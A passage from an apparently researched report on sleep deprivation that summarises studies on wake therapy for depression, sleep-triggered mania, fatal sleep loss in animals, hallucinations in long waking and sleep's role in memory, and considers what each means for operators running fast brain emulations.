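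Sleep deprivation made no detectable difference in the strict comparison. The packages did better at one week and at three months, but their other components may explain this. Because the strict comparison starts at one week, it can't rule out a strong effect that vanishes after a night or two. The 24-hour estimate in the looser analysis is close to zero, which weighs against a large overnight effect, though that analysis mixes different treatments. Mitter and colleagues rated the quality of the strict evidence as very low at every time point.

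The results of a recent trial are consistent with a brief effect in a minority of patients. In *Therapeutic sleep deprivation for major depressive disorder*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) kept 23 inpatients awake for 36 hours while 31 others slept normally, and everyone stayed on medication. Judging by the percentages reported for the third day, 8 of the 23 sleep-deprived patients had apparently responded, compared with 1 of the 31 others. The advantage was gone by the seventh day. Average depression scores never differed significantly between the groups, and many participants dropped out.

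Overall, a real but short-lived lift in some patients seems likely. The evidence for a lasting benefit from the sleep loss itself is poor.

### Attempts to hold the gain

Because sleep so often undoes the improvement, doctors have tried to protect it in several ways.

Lithium, a drug that stabilises mood, may help the antidepressant effect of sleep deprivation last. In *Ongoing lithium treatment prevents relapse after total sleep deprivation* (1999), 40 inpatients with bipolar depression went through three cycles of sleep deprivation. The improvement lasted in 13 of the 20 who had already taken lithium for at least six months, but in 2 of the 20 who took no psychiatric drugs. The patients were already on or off lithium when the study began, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

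Bright light may also help. Bipolar Network News' *One Night of Sleep Deprivation Can Rapidly Improve Depression* describes a 1996 study in which light of 3,000 lux, several times brighter than a normal room, stabilised the effect of partial sleep deprivation for up to seven days. In a study from 2000, morning light improved the response of bipolar patients and made them less sleepy.

A third method moves sleep earlier in the day. Riemann and Berger report that a week of early sleep after the sleepless night preserved the improvement. This suggests that relapse depends on when people sleep as well as whether they sleep, which would give the circadian clock a role. Martiny, Refsgaard and colleagues in Copenhagen combined methods in *The Day-to-Day Acute Effect of Wake Therapy in Patients with Major Depression* (2013), using daily light therapy and regular sleep times to prevent the usual relapse.

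Adding light therapy, earlier sleep or repeated sleepless nights to sleep deprivation is not clearly worthwhile for everyone. For bipolar depression, NeuRA (2019), an Australian research institute, found a medium-sized benefit from combining sleep deprivation with medication, possibly lasting up to four weeks. It found no further benefit from any of the three additions.

### When the mood keeps rising

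Colombo, Benedetti and Smeraldi (1999), in *Rate of switch from depression into mania after therapeutic sleep deprivation*, followed 206 people with bipolar depression through three cycles of treatment. Ten people (4.85%) developed mania and 12 (5.83%) developed hypomania, about one in nine in total. Colombo and colleagues judged these rates similar to those seen with antidepressant drugs. The study had no comparison group that slept, and some people with bipolar disorder would have switched anyway. *Sleep deprivation as treatment for depression* (Ioannou, Wartenberg and colleagues, 2020) reports rates of switching to mania between 2.7% and 10.7% across studies.

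Thomas Wehr, a psychiatrist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, gave sleep loss a much larger role. In *Sleep reduction as a final common pathway in the genesis of mania* (1987), he and his colleagues noted that very different events seem to trigger mania, including emotional shocks, changes in surroundings and drugs. All of these can reduce sleep, and Wehr's team proposed that the lost sleep brings on the episode. Mania then causes insomnia, so the process can continue after the original trigger has gone.

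The best support comes from experiments. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* reports that eight of nine patients whose moods switched frequently came out of depression when they stayed awake for 40 hours. Treatment that improves sleep also seems to protect people. *Vulnerability to bipolar disorder is linked to sleep and sleepiness* cites a study in which psychological therapy for insomnia between episodes lowered the rate of relapse into mania or hypomania.

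Evidence from everyday life is harder to interpret. In 17 studies of the early signs of mania, sleep disturbance was the most consistent sign, and a median of 77% of patients reported it. But poor sleep could be the first symptom of an episode that has already begun. The most-cited prospective study followed patients for six months and found that a sleep deficit predicted depressive symptoms but not mania. Wehr's loop therefore probably exists in some patients, but it is doubtful that every episode starts with it.

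### Who is vulnerable?

Among people with bipolar disorder, those with bipolar I, the type that includes full mania, seem most at risk. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* describes interviews with 3,140 patients. The odds of having bipolar I were 2.8 times as high among patients who said sleep loss triggered their high moods as among those who did not. Sleep loss as a trigger of low moods had no such link. However, patients gave these explanations afterwards, and people who have had a dramatic episode may search harder for a cause.

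People with no psychiatric history can also become manic after losing sleep. *Is SARS-CoV-2 a Risk Factor of Bipolar Disorder?* describes previously healthy people who became manic after several days of very short sleep, or a longer period of too little, and who recovered soon after they slept properly. Wehr also reported four people, some with bipolar disorder or depression and some with no earlier diagnosis, who developed mania or hypomania after losing one to several nights' sleep. Case reports like these show that this can happen, but not how often, because nobody publishes reports on the many healthy people who stay up all night and only get tired.

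### Adenosine and sleep pressure

Adenosine is an obvious candidate for the cause of the improvement because it adds to sleep pressure. Some researchers think it acts partly through glia, cells that support neurons. *Subjective Mood in Young Unmedicated Depressed Women* describes a related hypothesis based on the two-process model. People with depression may build up too little sleep pressure during the day, so a night awake would bring it closer to normal.

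Both ideas explain why a night's sleep undoes the benefit, but they have trouble explaining why a short nap can do the same. With the usual constants, sleep pressure reaches about 0.87 after 36 hours awake. A half-hour nap would lower it only to 0.78, well above the 0.62 of a healthy person's normal bedtime. If high sleep pressure were enough to lift depression, a short nap should do little harm. Wu and Bunney instead suggested that some process during sleep worsens depression. This fits the effect of naps better, although nobody has identified the process.

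Mitter and colleagues describe another hypothesis, which concerns how readily synapses change. Waking strengthens synapses overall. If they are too weak in depression, a night awake could bring them into the range where they change most easily. The same night could push a healthy brain's synapses past that range, which would explain why sleep loss can have opposite effects on mood. Small studies of patients offer some support, but the hypothesis still needs a direct test.

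### Dopamine

Neurons use dopamine to signal reward and to drive motivation and movement, so a surge of it could plausibly produce both a better mood and restless activity. Wu and colleagues at Northwestern University tested this in mice in 2023. *Dopamine release after acute sleep deprivation* (Lan, Chen and Cheng, 2024) describes the apparatus, an elevated platform with a rotating beam that kept the mice awake without anyone handling them. After acute sleep loss, several groups of dopamine neurons became abnormally excitable. The mice entered a hyperactive, mania-like state, and the sleep loss reversed a depression-like state that some of them had been in.

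Different dopamine systems seemed to drive the two changes. MDLinx's *The surprising antidepressant effects of sleep deprivation* reports that the antidepressant-like effect also depended on new connections between neurons, and disappeared when researchers disrupted them. If human brains work the same way, improved mood and driven behaviour could occur separately. But researchers can only infer a mouse's mood from its behaviour, and the experiment doesn't explain why most healthy people feel worse after a night awake.

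Human scans consistently show that sleep loss affects dopamine, but leave it unclear how. *Sleep Disorders* notes that a tracer which attaches to certain dopamine receptors binds less after sleep deprivation. This could be because extra dopamine is occupying the receptors or because there are fewer of them. *Circadian and Homeostatic Modulation of Multi-Unit Activity in Midbrain Dopaminergic Structures* cites work on healthy volunteers that favours a drop in receptors, which would not necessarily strengthen dopamine signalling.

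Another 2023 study scanned depressed and healthy people before and after a night awake. Nautilus' *When Sleep Deprivation Is an Antidepressant* reports that 43% of the depressed participants improved, while most healthy ones felt worse. Jackson's *One night of total sleep deprivation shown to have antidepressant effect* (2023) reports that in both groups, better mood went with a stronger connection between the amygdala and the cingulate cortex. Five nights of short sleep weakened a similar connection in Motomura's healthy volunteers. The connection may therefore follow mood more closely than sleep, though a correlation can't show whether the connection changes mood or mood changes the connection.

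### An emulation that seems to be thriving

An operator watching for sleep loss would probably look for slow responses and low mood. An emulation becoming hypomanic might instead, at least early on, work eagerly, produce a great deal, report feeling excellent and ask for less sleep. An operator who wanted continuous work could easily conclude, wrongly, that the emulation had adapted. Because the emulation runs fast, it could act on many bad decisions before anyone outside looked closely.

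If a depressed emulation's mood improves after a night awake, its operator has a reason to keep it awake, because sleep would probably bring the low mood back. Cutting its sleep short could also improve its mood, since depressed patients improve even after losing only the second half of a night's sleep.

This assumes that the emulation reproduces the systems responsible, and nobody knows for certain which those are. An emulation without dopamine signalling might experience neither the relief from depression nor the mania. If an operator removed sleepiness but left dopamine signalling alone, the emulation might keep the drive but lose the fatigue that normally leads a person to stop.

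Choosing a healthy volunteer lowers the risk but can't remove it, because a vulnerability may never have shown itself in someone who has always slept well. Every copy would share that vulnerability. The operator could test copies by keeping them awake, but the test could put a copy through mania, and one calm result might mean little. Suppose a vulnerable emulation had the same one-in-nine chance of switching as the patients of Colombo and colleagues, and that chance varied independently from run to run. The operator would need 27 runs, each with three sleepless nights, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one switch. If instead the patients who switched would do so every time, one run would be enough.

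A gentler check is to offer the emulation sleep. People who have been awake for 40 hours normally fall asleep quickly, so the operator should worry if an emulation that has been up that long feels no need for rest, however good its work looks. The operator should also have someone else judge the emulation's work, since people judge their own ideas poorly when manic.

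## Can lack of sleep kill, and is the brain or the body what fails?

Rats die when researchers keep them awake for weeks, and most of the mice in a recent four-day experiment died too. Most of the damage researchers have found is outside the brain, so an emulation without a body should escape it. Wake therapy for depression keeps patients up for about 36 hours, but people who stay awake for several days often start to hallucinate and lose touch with reality, and an emulation could well do the same.

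### Rats on a turning disk

It is hard to keep an animal awake for long without doing something else unpleasant to it. Rechtschaffen, Bergmann and colleagues (1989) explain in *SLEEP-DEPRIVATION IN THE RAT .1. CONCEPTUAL ISSUES* that scientists had neglected several older studies because the harsh stimulation, rather than the sleep loss, might have caused the harm.

Allan Rechtschaffen's laboratory at the University of Chicago built an apparatus to separate the two causes. Two rats share a round disk above shallow water, divided by a partition. Electrodes record the brain waves of the rat being deprived of sleep. When it starts to doze, the disk turns slowly, and both rats must walk to stay out of the water. When it wakes, the disk stops, and the other rat, the yoked control, can sleep. Both rats go through the same turns of the disk, but only one loses nearly all its sleep. *Manifold hepatoprotective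 actions*, a recent liver study, used a version of this apparatus with water 5 cm deep and a disk turning 3.5 times a minute.

The sleep-deprived rats died within two to four weeks, according to the review *Neural Consequences of Chronic Short Sleep*. They ate more than usual but lost a lot of weight, and sores developed on their skin. *Functional consequences of sustained sleep deprivation in the rat* (1995) reports that their energy use nearly doubled. Their body temperature fell late in the deprivation. Many died of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, though in some cases nobody could find the cause of death.

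Partial sleep loss can also kill rats. *Sleep deprivation in the rat* (Rechtschaffen, Bergmann and colleagues, 1989) describes the same fatal syndrome in rats that lost only REM sleep and in rats with disrupted non-REM sleep.

Rats close to death could apparently make a full physical recovery if they slept undisturbed for two weeks. Their brains also looked surprisingly healthy, with no increase in dying cells or other signs of degeneration in six to ten slices from across the brain. But a neuron can be alive and still work badly, so the slices rule out widespread cell death but are much weaker evidence about how well the brains worked.

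### Was it the stress?

Critics have argued that stress from the procedure killed the rats. Rechtschaffen and Bergmann (2002), in *Sleep Deprivation in the Rat*, replied that the animals showed few or none of the usual signs of stress, such as stomach ulcers, enlarged adrenal glands or a rise in stress hormones. Geissmann, Beckwith and Gilestro (2019), in *Most sleep does not serve a vital function*, remain unconvinced, because the rats could end up in the water hundreds of times a day. They also note that pigeons survived long sleep deprivation in the same kind of apparatus.

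The yoked controls make it unlikely that walking or water alone killed the rats. They can't rule out a combination of these with sleep loss, because a turn of the disk may be much harder on an exhausted animal than on one that has just napped. Sleep loss was almost certainly necessary for these deaths, but it may not have been sufficient. This matters for an emulation because an operator who had removed its sleepiness would not have to keep waking it up.

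### Damage in the gut and the immune system

More recently, researchers have looked for the organ that fails. In *Sleep Loss Can Cause Death through Accumulation of Reactive Oxygen Species in the Gut* (2020), Vaccaro and colleagues at Harvard Medical School kept flies awake by activating particular neurons, and mice by gentle mechanical stimulation. In both animals, unstable molecules that damage cells, called reactive oxygen species, built up in the gut. Harvard reported that the build-up always came before death in the sleep-deprived flies.

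Vaccaro and colleagues then neutralised these molecules with antioxidants, and flies that slept little or not at all lived about as long as normal. Making the flies produce extra antioxidant enzymes only in the gut also worked. This is strong evidence that gut damage killed the flies, because their brains were still just as short of sleep. The mice showed the same damage, but the team tested survival only in flies.

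*Neurofibromin 1 mediates sleep depth in Drosophila* adds that the gut becomes leaky as the damage builds up. Bacteria could then spread from the gut to the rest of the body, which would fit the sepsis in Rechtschaffen's rats.

*Prolonged sleep deprivation induces a cytokine-storm-like syndrome in mammals* (Sang et al., 2023) describes a different route from sleep loss to death in mice. Water stopped the mice from curling up to sleep, which kept them awake 96% of the time. After four days they had severe inflammation, and about 80% died. Sleep loss had raised the level of prostaglandin D2, a signalling molecule, in their brains. The molecule crossed into the blood and set off something like a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release so many inflammatory signals that they harm the body. Blocking the molecule's action greatly reduced the inflammation.

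In this case the fatal process starts in the brain, although the harm happens elsewhere. The mice also died several times faster than Rechtschaffen's rats. The difference in species may explain this, but four days of contact with water could itself be very stressful, so the old objection about stress applies here too. It is also unclear whether people respond in the same way. *From gut dysbiosis to synaptic dysfunction in insomnia-associated depression*, a 2026 review, notes that the evidence for this pathway comes mainly from animals and that its role in the depression that accompanies insomnia is unproven.

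### Flies that lived with almost no sleep

Geissmann and colleagues tried to disturb their flies as little as possible. Each fly lived in its own small tube, which spun for one second whenever the fly had kept still for 20 seconds. Over their lives, the flies lost about 96% of their sleep. The table shows how long each group of 38 to 40 flies lived.

| Flies | Median life, undisturbed | Median life, sleep-deprived |
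|---|---|---|
| Males | 46.0 days | 41.5 days |
| Females | 41.0 days | 37.5 days |

The reduction in lifespan was statistically significant only in females, although males lost slightly more days. The experiment had too few flies to rule out that sleep loss shortens life by around a tenth in both sexes, but it does show that flies can survive for weeks on very little sleep. Some need very little anyway. Of 881 undisturbed females, three averaged 15 minutes of sleep a day or less.

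The flies may still have slept for less than 20 seconds at a time, and Geissmann and colleagues accept that this might be enough to keep a fly alive. They add that this explanation becomes circular if people keep lowering the amount of sleep they consider necessary to fit each new result.

Genetic studies are just as divided. *Genetic sleep deprivation* describes one mutation that shortens both sleep and life, and others that shorten only sleep. *Sleep-length differences are associated with altered longevity in the fruit fly* (Thompson, Su and colleagues, 2020) reports that short-sleeping strains lived about 16% longer than long-sleeping ones. The strains also differ in other inherited traits, so this doesn't show that losing sleep is good for flies. But their longer lives would be hard to explain if every lost hour of sleep did lasting damage.

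### Fatal familial insomnia

Fatal familial insomnia is a rare inherited disease in which patients progressively lose the ability to sleep, and all of them die. People sometimes cite it as proof that sleeplessness kills humans.

A mutation in the gene for the prion protein, which is common in neurons, causes fatal familial insomnia. The altered protein can fold into an abnormal shape and make normal copies do the same. *Pedigree analysis and genetic inheritance of fatal familial insomnia (FFI)* describes how the misfolded protein builds up in the brain. The protein destroys neurons mainly in the thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays signals to the cortex and helps produce sleep. *Fatal familial insomnia presenting with agrypnia excitata* reports that nighttime recordings of patients show no slow-wave sleep.

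Symptoms begin at about age 49 on average, and patients live for about another 18 months, with a range of 8 to 72 months, according to *An overview of human prion diseases*. Patients also develop muscle jerks, poor coordination, and trouble speaking and swallowing. The nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure become overactive. *Small-Molecule Theranostic Probes* reports that the damage later spreads to the cortex and cerebellum.

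Fatal familial insomnia destroys so much of the brain that it could kill patients even if they slept normally. The same mutation, combined with a different variant elsewhere in the gene, causes Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is also fatal. Geissmann and colleagues cite better evidence from mice with versions of fatal familial insomnia. These mice suffer brain degeneration and die early, but they don't become sleepless. Insomnia may well make patients' lives shorter and more miserable, but we can't conclude from their deaths that it would kill a person with a healthy brain.

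An emulation would not develop the disease unless it reproduced the misfolding of proteins. But it would inherit any damage already present in the volunteer's thalamus. If that damage prevented sleep, giving the emulation more time to sleep wouldn't help.

### Eleven days awake

For a science project, Randy Gardner, a 17-year-old in San Diego, set out in December 1963 to break the record for staying awake. He stopped in January 1964 after 264 hours awake. The sleep researcher William Dement and a navy doctor, John Ross, observed him for part of that time.

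The measurements in Gardner's famous case were limited. Nobody recorded his brain waves continuously for the eleven days, so he may have slept for a few seconds at a time without anyone noticing. The standard vigilance test did not exist yet. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) includes one 264-hour case, evidently Gardner's, with evidence on symptoms from interviews or self-reports. The paper lists changes in vision and mood for this case, but no delusions.

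Others fared worse after less time awake. After seven days awake for a radio marathon, one man felt responsible for the conflict between Egypt and Israel and believed that a female agent in Florida wanted to send him back to the Suez Canal. He turned out to have a history of mental illness. *Interactions of Gut Microbiota, Endotoxemia, Immune Function, and Diet in Exertional Heatstroke* mentions a nine-day attempt that ended in collapse and a stay in hospital, without giving the cause.

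Rechtschaffen's rats took two to four weeks to die, and a human body might take longer, so Gardner's survival doesn't show that people can do without sleep indefinitely. Everson (1995), who worked on the rat experiments, compares sleep to food and water, which the body needs even though going without either for a short time does little harm. Human deaths from total sleep loss are known only from anecdotes, and no ethical experiment could settle the question.

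### From distortions to delusions

Waters and colleagues reviewed 21 studies in which 760 healthy people stayed awake for between one and eleven nights. They relied heavily on old experiments, because researchers now consider it unethical to keep people awake for more than about 48 hours. Symptoms appeared in much the same order across studies. The last column of the table converts the times for an emulation running at k = 1,000.

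| Time awake | Typical new symptoms | Outside time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 24–48 hours | Distorted vision, anxiety, irritability, feeling detached from oneself, losing track of time | 1.4–2.9 minutes |
| 48–90 hours | Complex hallucinations, jumbled thinking | 2.9–5.4 minutes |
| After 72 hours | Delusions | After 4.3 minutes |
| Fifth day | Sudden decline, with lasting hallucinations, firm delusions and aggression | 5.8–7.2 minutes |

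Vision usually changes first. A room may look larger than it is, or a stationary object may seem to move. People then have illusions, mistaking a real thing for something else, such as a jacket for an animal. Later they hallucinate things that aren't there. Early on, they tend to doubt what they see. As the experiences continue, they gradually accept them as real, and only then form delusions to explain them. One man became convinced that the other participants were planning to stab him in the back with a penknife.

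The order in which symptoms appear is more reliable than the reported rates. Only 11% of 350 soldiers reported perceptual changes during 112 hours awake, while all 27 students in a 100-hour study did. Methods varied widely, and few of the older studies used proper symptom scales. Suggestion may also have played a part, since all 12 participants in one experiment hallucinated the same hat. Waters and colleagues warn that stress could account for some of the symptoms.

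Most people recovered after sleeping, but in five studies some participants stayed confused, low, manic or deluded for days or weeks. Two of these studies included a person with a documented history of mental illness, but that doesn't account for every case.

### What an emulation without a body would escape

Sleep loss couldn't kill an emulation of a brain alone in any of the ways that researchers have traced in rats, flies and mice, because sepsis, a leaking gut and a cytokine storm all need living tissue. Prostaglandin D2, the signal that starts the process, might rise in a simulated brain as it did in Sang's mice, but there would be no blood for it to enter. A simulated body would be just as safe unless engineers modelled its gut and immune cells in detail, which they would have little reason to do.

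The emulation would also lose a crude safeguard, because without a body whose collapse would end its waking, it could keep running however disordered the mind became. Nobody knows what months without any sleep do to a mammal's brain, because in the rat experiments the animals' bodies failed within weeks.

The mental breakdown is much more likely to carry over to an emulation, because it seems to arise in the brain's own processing. Waters and colleagues suggest that a sleepless brain turns inward and its senses constrain it less, so a fast emulation with little to look at while it waits for replies from outside might hallucinate sooner than a person in a busy laboratory. But some human symptoms may depend on tired eye muscles, stress hormones or inflammation, which an emulation could lack. The human timetable is therefore only a rough guide to when an emulation's judgement would fail.

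It would still be reckless to rely on the emulation to report that something is wrong, since people who are becoming deluded stop questioning what they see. At k = 1,000, an emulation could match Gardner's record while its operator stepped out for 16 minutes. An automatic limit on subjective waking time, set well below 48 hours, would prevent this. Waiting for obvious symptoms is riskier, because some sleep-deprived people come to believe that others are controlling them, and it would be hard to talk an emulation out of that belief when its operator really can pause, copy or alter it.

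## What does sleep do for memory and learning?

Even if limiting its time awake keeps an emulation from hallucinating, too little sleep might make it forget some of what it has learned and reduce its ability to learn more. Researchers have two main ideas about how sleep helps memory. One is that the sleeping brain replays recent experiences and stores them more securely. The other is that it weakens synapses that learning strengthened during the day. Both have experimental support, though a single missed night harms memory less than people often assume. Artificial neural networks can also benefit from sleep-like phases, but engineers can get some of the same benefits without them.

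### Replay

The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, records new experiences quickly. The cortex learns more slowly but holds knowledge for years. According to the theory of active systems consolidation, the hippocampus keeps reactivating new memories during sleep, mainly slow-wave sleep, and the cortex gradually builds its own version and links it to what the person already knows.

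Much of the evidence for reactivation comes from rats. Their hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. If a rat runs past spots A, B and C, the matching cells fire in that order and tend to repeat it during later slow-wave sleep. *Sleep for cognitive enhancement* reports that this replay is sometimes faster than the original and also happens in the visual and prefrontal cortex. Brain scans of people who have just learned their way around a place show similar reactivation.

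Three rhythms seem to control the timing of memory replay. Each slow wave lasts about a second, and during its active phase the thalamus often starts a spindle, a burst of roughly 12 to 15 cycles a second. Replay mostly happens during ripples, much faster bursts in the hippocampus that last around a tenth of a second. *Reactivating memories during sleep by odors* (2014) describes the reactivations as occurring within spindles during the excitable phase of the slow wave. The replayed memory would then reach the cortex when its neurons are most ready to respond.

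If this alignment matters, an emulation would have to reproduce it to within a few thousandths of a second. If modellers estimated the synaptic delays slightly wrong, the emulation might sleep soundly and produce all three rhythms but store very little of what it had learned.

### The scent of roses

To test whether replay during sleep helps memory, Björn Rasch and his colleagues triggered it deliberately in *Odor cues during slow-wave sleep prompt declarative memory consolidation* (2007). Volunteers smelled roses while they learned where matching pairs of pictures were on a screen, as in the card game Concentration. They also practised tapping a sequence with their fingers. That night the researchers released either the rose scent or an odourless substitute while the volunteers were in slow-wave sleep. NEJM describes 18 volunteers doing these two tasks, and CBS News' *Scent Strategy May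 Improve Memory* gives a total of 74 people, presumably across all the experiments.

People who smelled roses while learning locations and again during slow-wave sleep remembered more of the locations the next day, but they were no better at finger-tapping. Smelling the scent again during REM sleep or while awake had no effect. The scent also didn't help people who hadn't smelled it while learning, so it can't have worked simply by improving sleep. Brain scans showed that the hippocampus responded to the scent during sleep.

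The benefit is modest. Susanne Diekelmann, who works on the same method, told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that in a later experiment the matching scent helped people recall about 15% more locations, or roughly one and a half extra pairs. Shanahan, Gjorgieva and colleagues found that scents could also reactivate particular categories of learned material in the cortex (*Odor-evoked category reactivation in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex during sleep*). Cueing doesn't help every memory, though. Denis and Payne (2024) replayed sounds to 31 sleepers and improved their memory for neutral objects but not for upsetting ones (*Targeted Memory Reactivation during Nonrapid Eye Movement Sleep*).

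These experiments are good evidence that reactivation during slow-wave sleep strengthens some memories, but weaker evidence that this strengthening requires sleep. The scent did not improve memory in people who were awake, possibly because new sights and sounds interfered with the cue.

### How much memory does a missed night cost?

*Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (Newbury, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) pooled experiments in which healthy adults missed at least one full night of sleep, either before or after learning something. The table shows standardised differences, as in the earlier table on mood, and a larger number means worse memory in the people who lost sleep.

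| | Sleep lost after learning | Sleep lost before learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and participants | 45 reports, 1,616 people | 31 reports, 927 people |
| Effect (95% interval) | 0.28 (0.18 to 0.38) | 0.62 (0.47 to 0.77) |
| Effect after correcting for unpublished results | 0.17 (0.09 to 0.25) | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.60) |
| Average study's chance of detecting the uncorrected effect | 14% | 55% |

If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of people who slept will remember more than a typical person who stayed up the night after studying, or about 57% after the correction. For a typical person who stayed up the night before studying, the figure is about 73%, or 68% after the correction. Missing a night would therefore impair an emulation's ability to learn new material more than its memory of what it had already studied. Part of that impairment may come from lapses of attention during the lesson,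 not from any change in memory itself.

Newbury and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the exact figures. A study comparing two groups would need about 410 people to reliably detect the effect of sleep loss after learning, and none of the studies came close to that reliability. Researchers had filed their plans in advance for only one of the studies. Among the studies of sleep loss after learning, those that best reported whom they had included and excluded tended to find no effect.

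Recovery sleep roughly halves the memory deficit caused by a sleepless night after learning. The effect was 0.41 when researchers tested people straight after the sleepless night and 0.18 when they let them sleep first. In one experiment that Newbury and colleagues describe, people who had missed a night's sleep remembered fewer word pairs the next day, but after two nights of recovery sleep they did as well as people who hadn't missed one. The hippocampus may hold new memories until the brain can consolidate them. Another possibility is that sleep protects memories from interference, because a sleeper takes in nothing new. If so, the sleepers' advantage would shrink over the following days as both groups have new experiences.

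Memory for skills such as finger-tapping suffered about twice as much as memory for facts and events (0.45 against 0.22). A theory centred on the hippocampus doesn't easily explain this, because people don't seem to need the hippocampus to learn such skills. However, some people with hippocampal damage learned a tapping sequence as well as anyone else but didn't show the usual improvement after a night's sleep, so the hippocampus may be involved after the initial learning.

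Almost all these results concern a single night. If the hippocampus is a temporary store, an emulation could probably put off sleep for a night with little harm to its memories, but nobody knows what would happen after a subjective month, when the store might be full.

### Weakening synapses to keep learning

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis in the early 2000s. Under this hypothesis, learning during the day strengthens more synapses than it weakens. Strong synapses take up space and use energy. They also make neurons less selective, because a neuron with many strong inputs fires in response to a wide range of signals. During slow-wave sleep, the brain weakens synapses overall, but strong ones stay stronger than weak ones.

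Weakening all of a neuron's inputs can make a memory clearer. Suppose a neuron has four inputs and ignores any weaker than 0.20 because it can't distinguish them from background noise. Two inputs carry something worth remembering. The other two grew during the day only because they happened to be active at the right moment. Sleep then multiplies the strength of all four by 0.8.

| Input | Evening strength | Strength after sleep | Effect in the morning |
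|---|---|---|---|
| Old memory | 0.80 | 0.64 | Kept |
| Today's lesson | 0.60 | 0.48 | Kept |
| Coincidence | 0.24 | 0.19 | Lost in noise |
| Another coincidence | 0.22 | 0.18 | Lost in noise |

In the evening, a quarter of the neuron's effective input (0.46 out of 1.86) comes from coincidences. By morning none of it does, and the old memory is still stronger than the new lesson by a ratio of 4 to 3. The neuron also has more room to strengthen its inputs the next day. A reset would remove the coincidences too, but it would also discard the lesson.

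Engineers use a similar technique, called weight decay, when they train artificial networks. A weight is the number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. At each training step, the network updates every weight w by the rule

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · g,

where g is the direction in which the error grows, η is the size of the step, and λ sets the strength of the decay. With ηλ at 0.0001, a weight that learning leaves alone shrinks by 20% in about 2,230 steps, as much as it would in one night in the example. Weight decay runs continuously during learning and needs no offline phase. If sleep does nothing except shrink every synapse by the same proportion, an emulation could do the same while awake.

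But uniform shrinking would erase old memories too quickly. If the old memory in the table went unused, it would fall below 0.20 on the seventh night, yet people remember things for years without practice. Any workable version of the hypothesis has to protect some synapses, and later versions do this through competition. The sleeping brain spontaneously reactivates both old and new memories, and the synapses that take part most strongly and consistently survive. Being offline helps because the brain can sample everything it knows, not just what the current task requires. If an emulation spent subjective months on one problem, continuous decay might slowly erase whatever it didn't use for that problem.

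### Evidence from mice

Cirelli and Tononi's laboratory tested the hypothesis with electron microscopes, as they describe in *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure* (2020). Stronger synapses are usually bigger, so if the hypothesis is right, synapses should on average be smaller after sleep. In the study that produced the main result, published in 2017, Luisa de Vivo and colleagues compared young mice that had slept for most of the previous six to eight hours with mice that had been awake, either by choice or because the researchers kept them up.

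*Structural synaptic plasticity across sleep and wake* reconstructed about 8,400 spines, the small outgrowths on which most excitatory synapses sit, from the brains of mice. The area where the two neurons meet at a synapse was 18% smaller on average after sleep than after wakefulness. The time of day made no difference, which rules out the circadian clock as the cause. Small and medium-sized synapses, about 80% of the total, shrank roughly in proportion to their size, but the largest didn't shrink. Strong old memories might survive because they depend on these large synapses. The researchers had to kill each mouse to examine its brain, so they compared different mice and couldn't watch the same synapse change over time.

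In the same year, Graham Diering and colleagues described a possible mechanism. *Molecular Mechanisms of Memory Consolidation That Operate During Sleep* explains that a protein called Homer1a moves into synapses during sleep and helps remove receptors for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signal. Noradrenaline keeps Homer1a out while the animal is awake, and adenosine, which builds up with time awake, lets it in. Mice without Homer1a lacked these synaptic changes. When researchers blocked part of this pathway in sleeping mice, the animals later showed fear in situations that should have felt safe, but blocking it in awake mice had no such effect.

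Homer1a also connects sleep to the way cultured neurons scale down their synapses. *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep* describes an experiment in which cultured neurons were exposed for 48 hours to a drug that made them fire too much. They responded by weakening all their synapses to about 66% of the original strength. *Homeostatic synaptic scaling* reports that cultured neurons without Homer1a can't make this kind of adjustment. Neurons can therefore scale down their synapses outside a sleeping animal, although this seems to take hours or days.

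### Does sleep strengthen synapses too?

Other laboratories have found no overall weakening, or even the opposite. In *Stability of neocortical synapses across sleep and wake states*, Cary and Turrigiano (2021) measured the strength of synapses in the visual and prefrontal cortex of young rats and found that it was the same after periods spent mostly asleep or mostly awake. Turrigiano's earlier work includes the experiment on cultured neurons, so she has no obvious reason to doubt that scaling exists. These results count against the idea that scaling happens everywhere in the cortex every night.

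Some studies have found that particular synapses grow stronger during sleep, as replay theories predict. A July 2026 paper, *Sleep differentially modulates synaptic vesicle protein 2A and spine density*, found that spines disappeared during sleep while a protein on the sending side of the synapse became more plentiful.

The hypothesis can accommodate many of these findings because it concerns only the net change, which also makes it hard to refute. *Erasing Synapses in Sleep*, a critique of the hypothesis, calls the word "net" rather vague.

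The most detailed data on single neurons come from zebrafish larvae, which are transparent enough for researchers to watch the same synapses for days. In *Sleep pressure modulates single-neuron synapse number in zebrafish*, Suppermpool, Lyons and colleagues (2024) made synapses glow in neurons of the tectum, a visual area. The average number of synapses per neuron rose from 137 to 153 during the day, then fell to 146 by the next morning. Some types of neuron followed this pattern strongly, but many neurons of another type gained synapses at night.

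The researchers then kept some larvae awake for the first four hours of the night by nudging them with a paintbrush. Neurons in these fish gained 2.8 synapses an hour, while those in the undisturbed fish lost 1.7. Once the sleep-deprived fish could sleep, their neurons lost 2.2 an hour. Both groups were at the same point in their circadian cycle, so sleep itself must have made the difference.

Undisturbed fish lost synapses only in the first part of the night, when sleep pressure was high. When the researchers used drugs to induce sleep at low sleep pressure, the fish lost synapses only if the researchers also raised adenosine and blocked noradrenaline. Suppermpool and colleagues conclude that not all sleep is equally useful for reducing synapse numbers. An emulation that could switch into a sleeping state on command, but lacked the chemical signals that come with real tiredness, might sleep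 for eight subjective hours and wake with its synapses unchanged. This inference is very uncertain because it extends a finding in larval fish to human brains.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. Sleep reduces synapses in many neurons, especially after long waking, but the change varies by cell type, brain region and age, and some synapses strengthen at the same time. An engineer who replaced sleep with a single scaling factor for the whole brain would probably fail to reproduce these differences.

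### A brain that drifts out of balance

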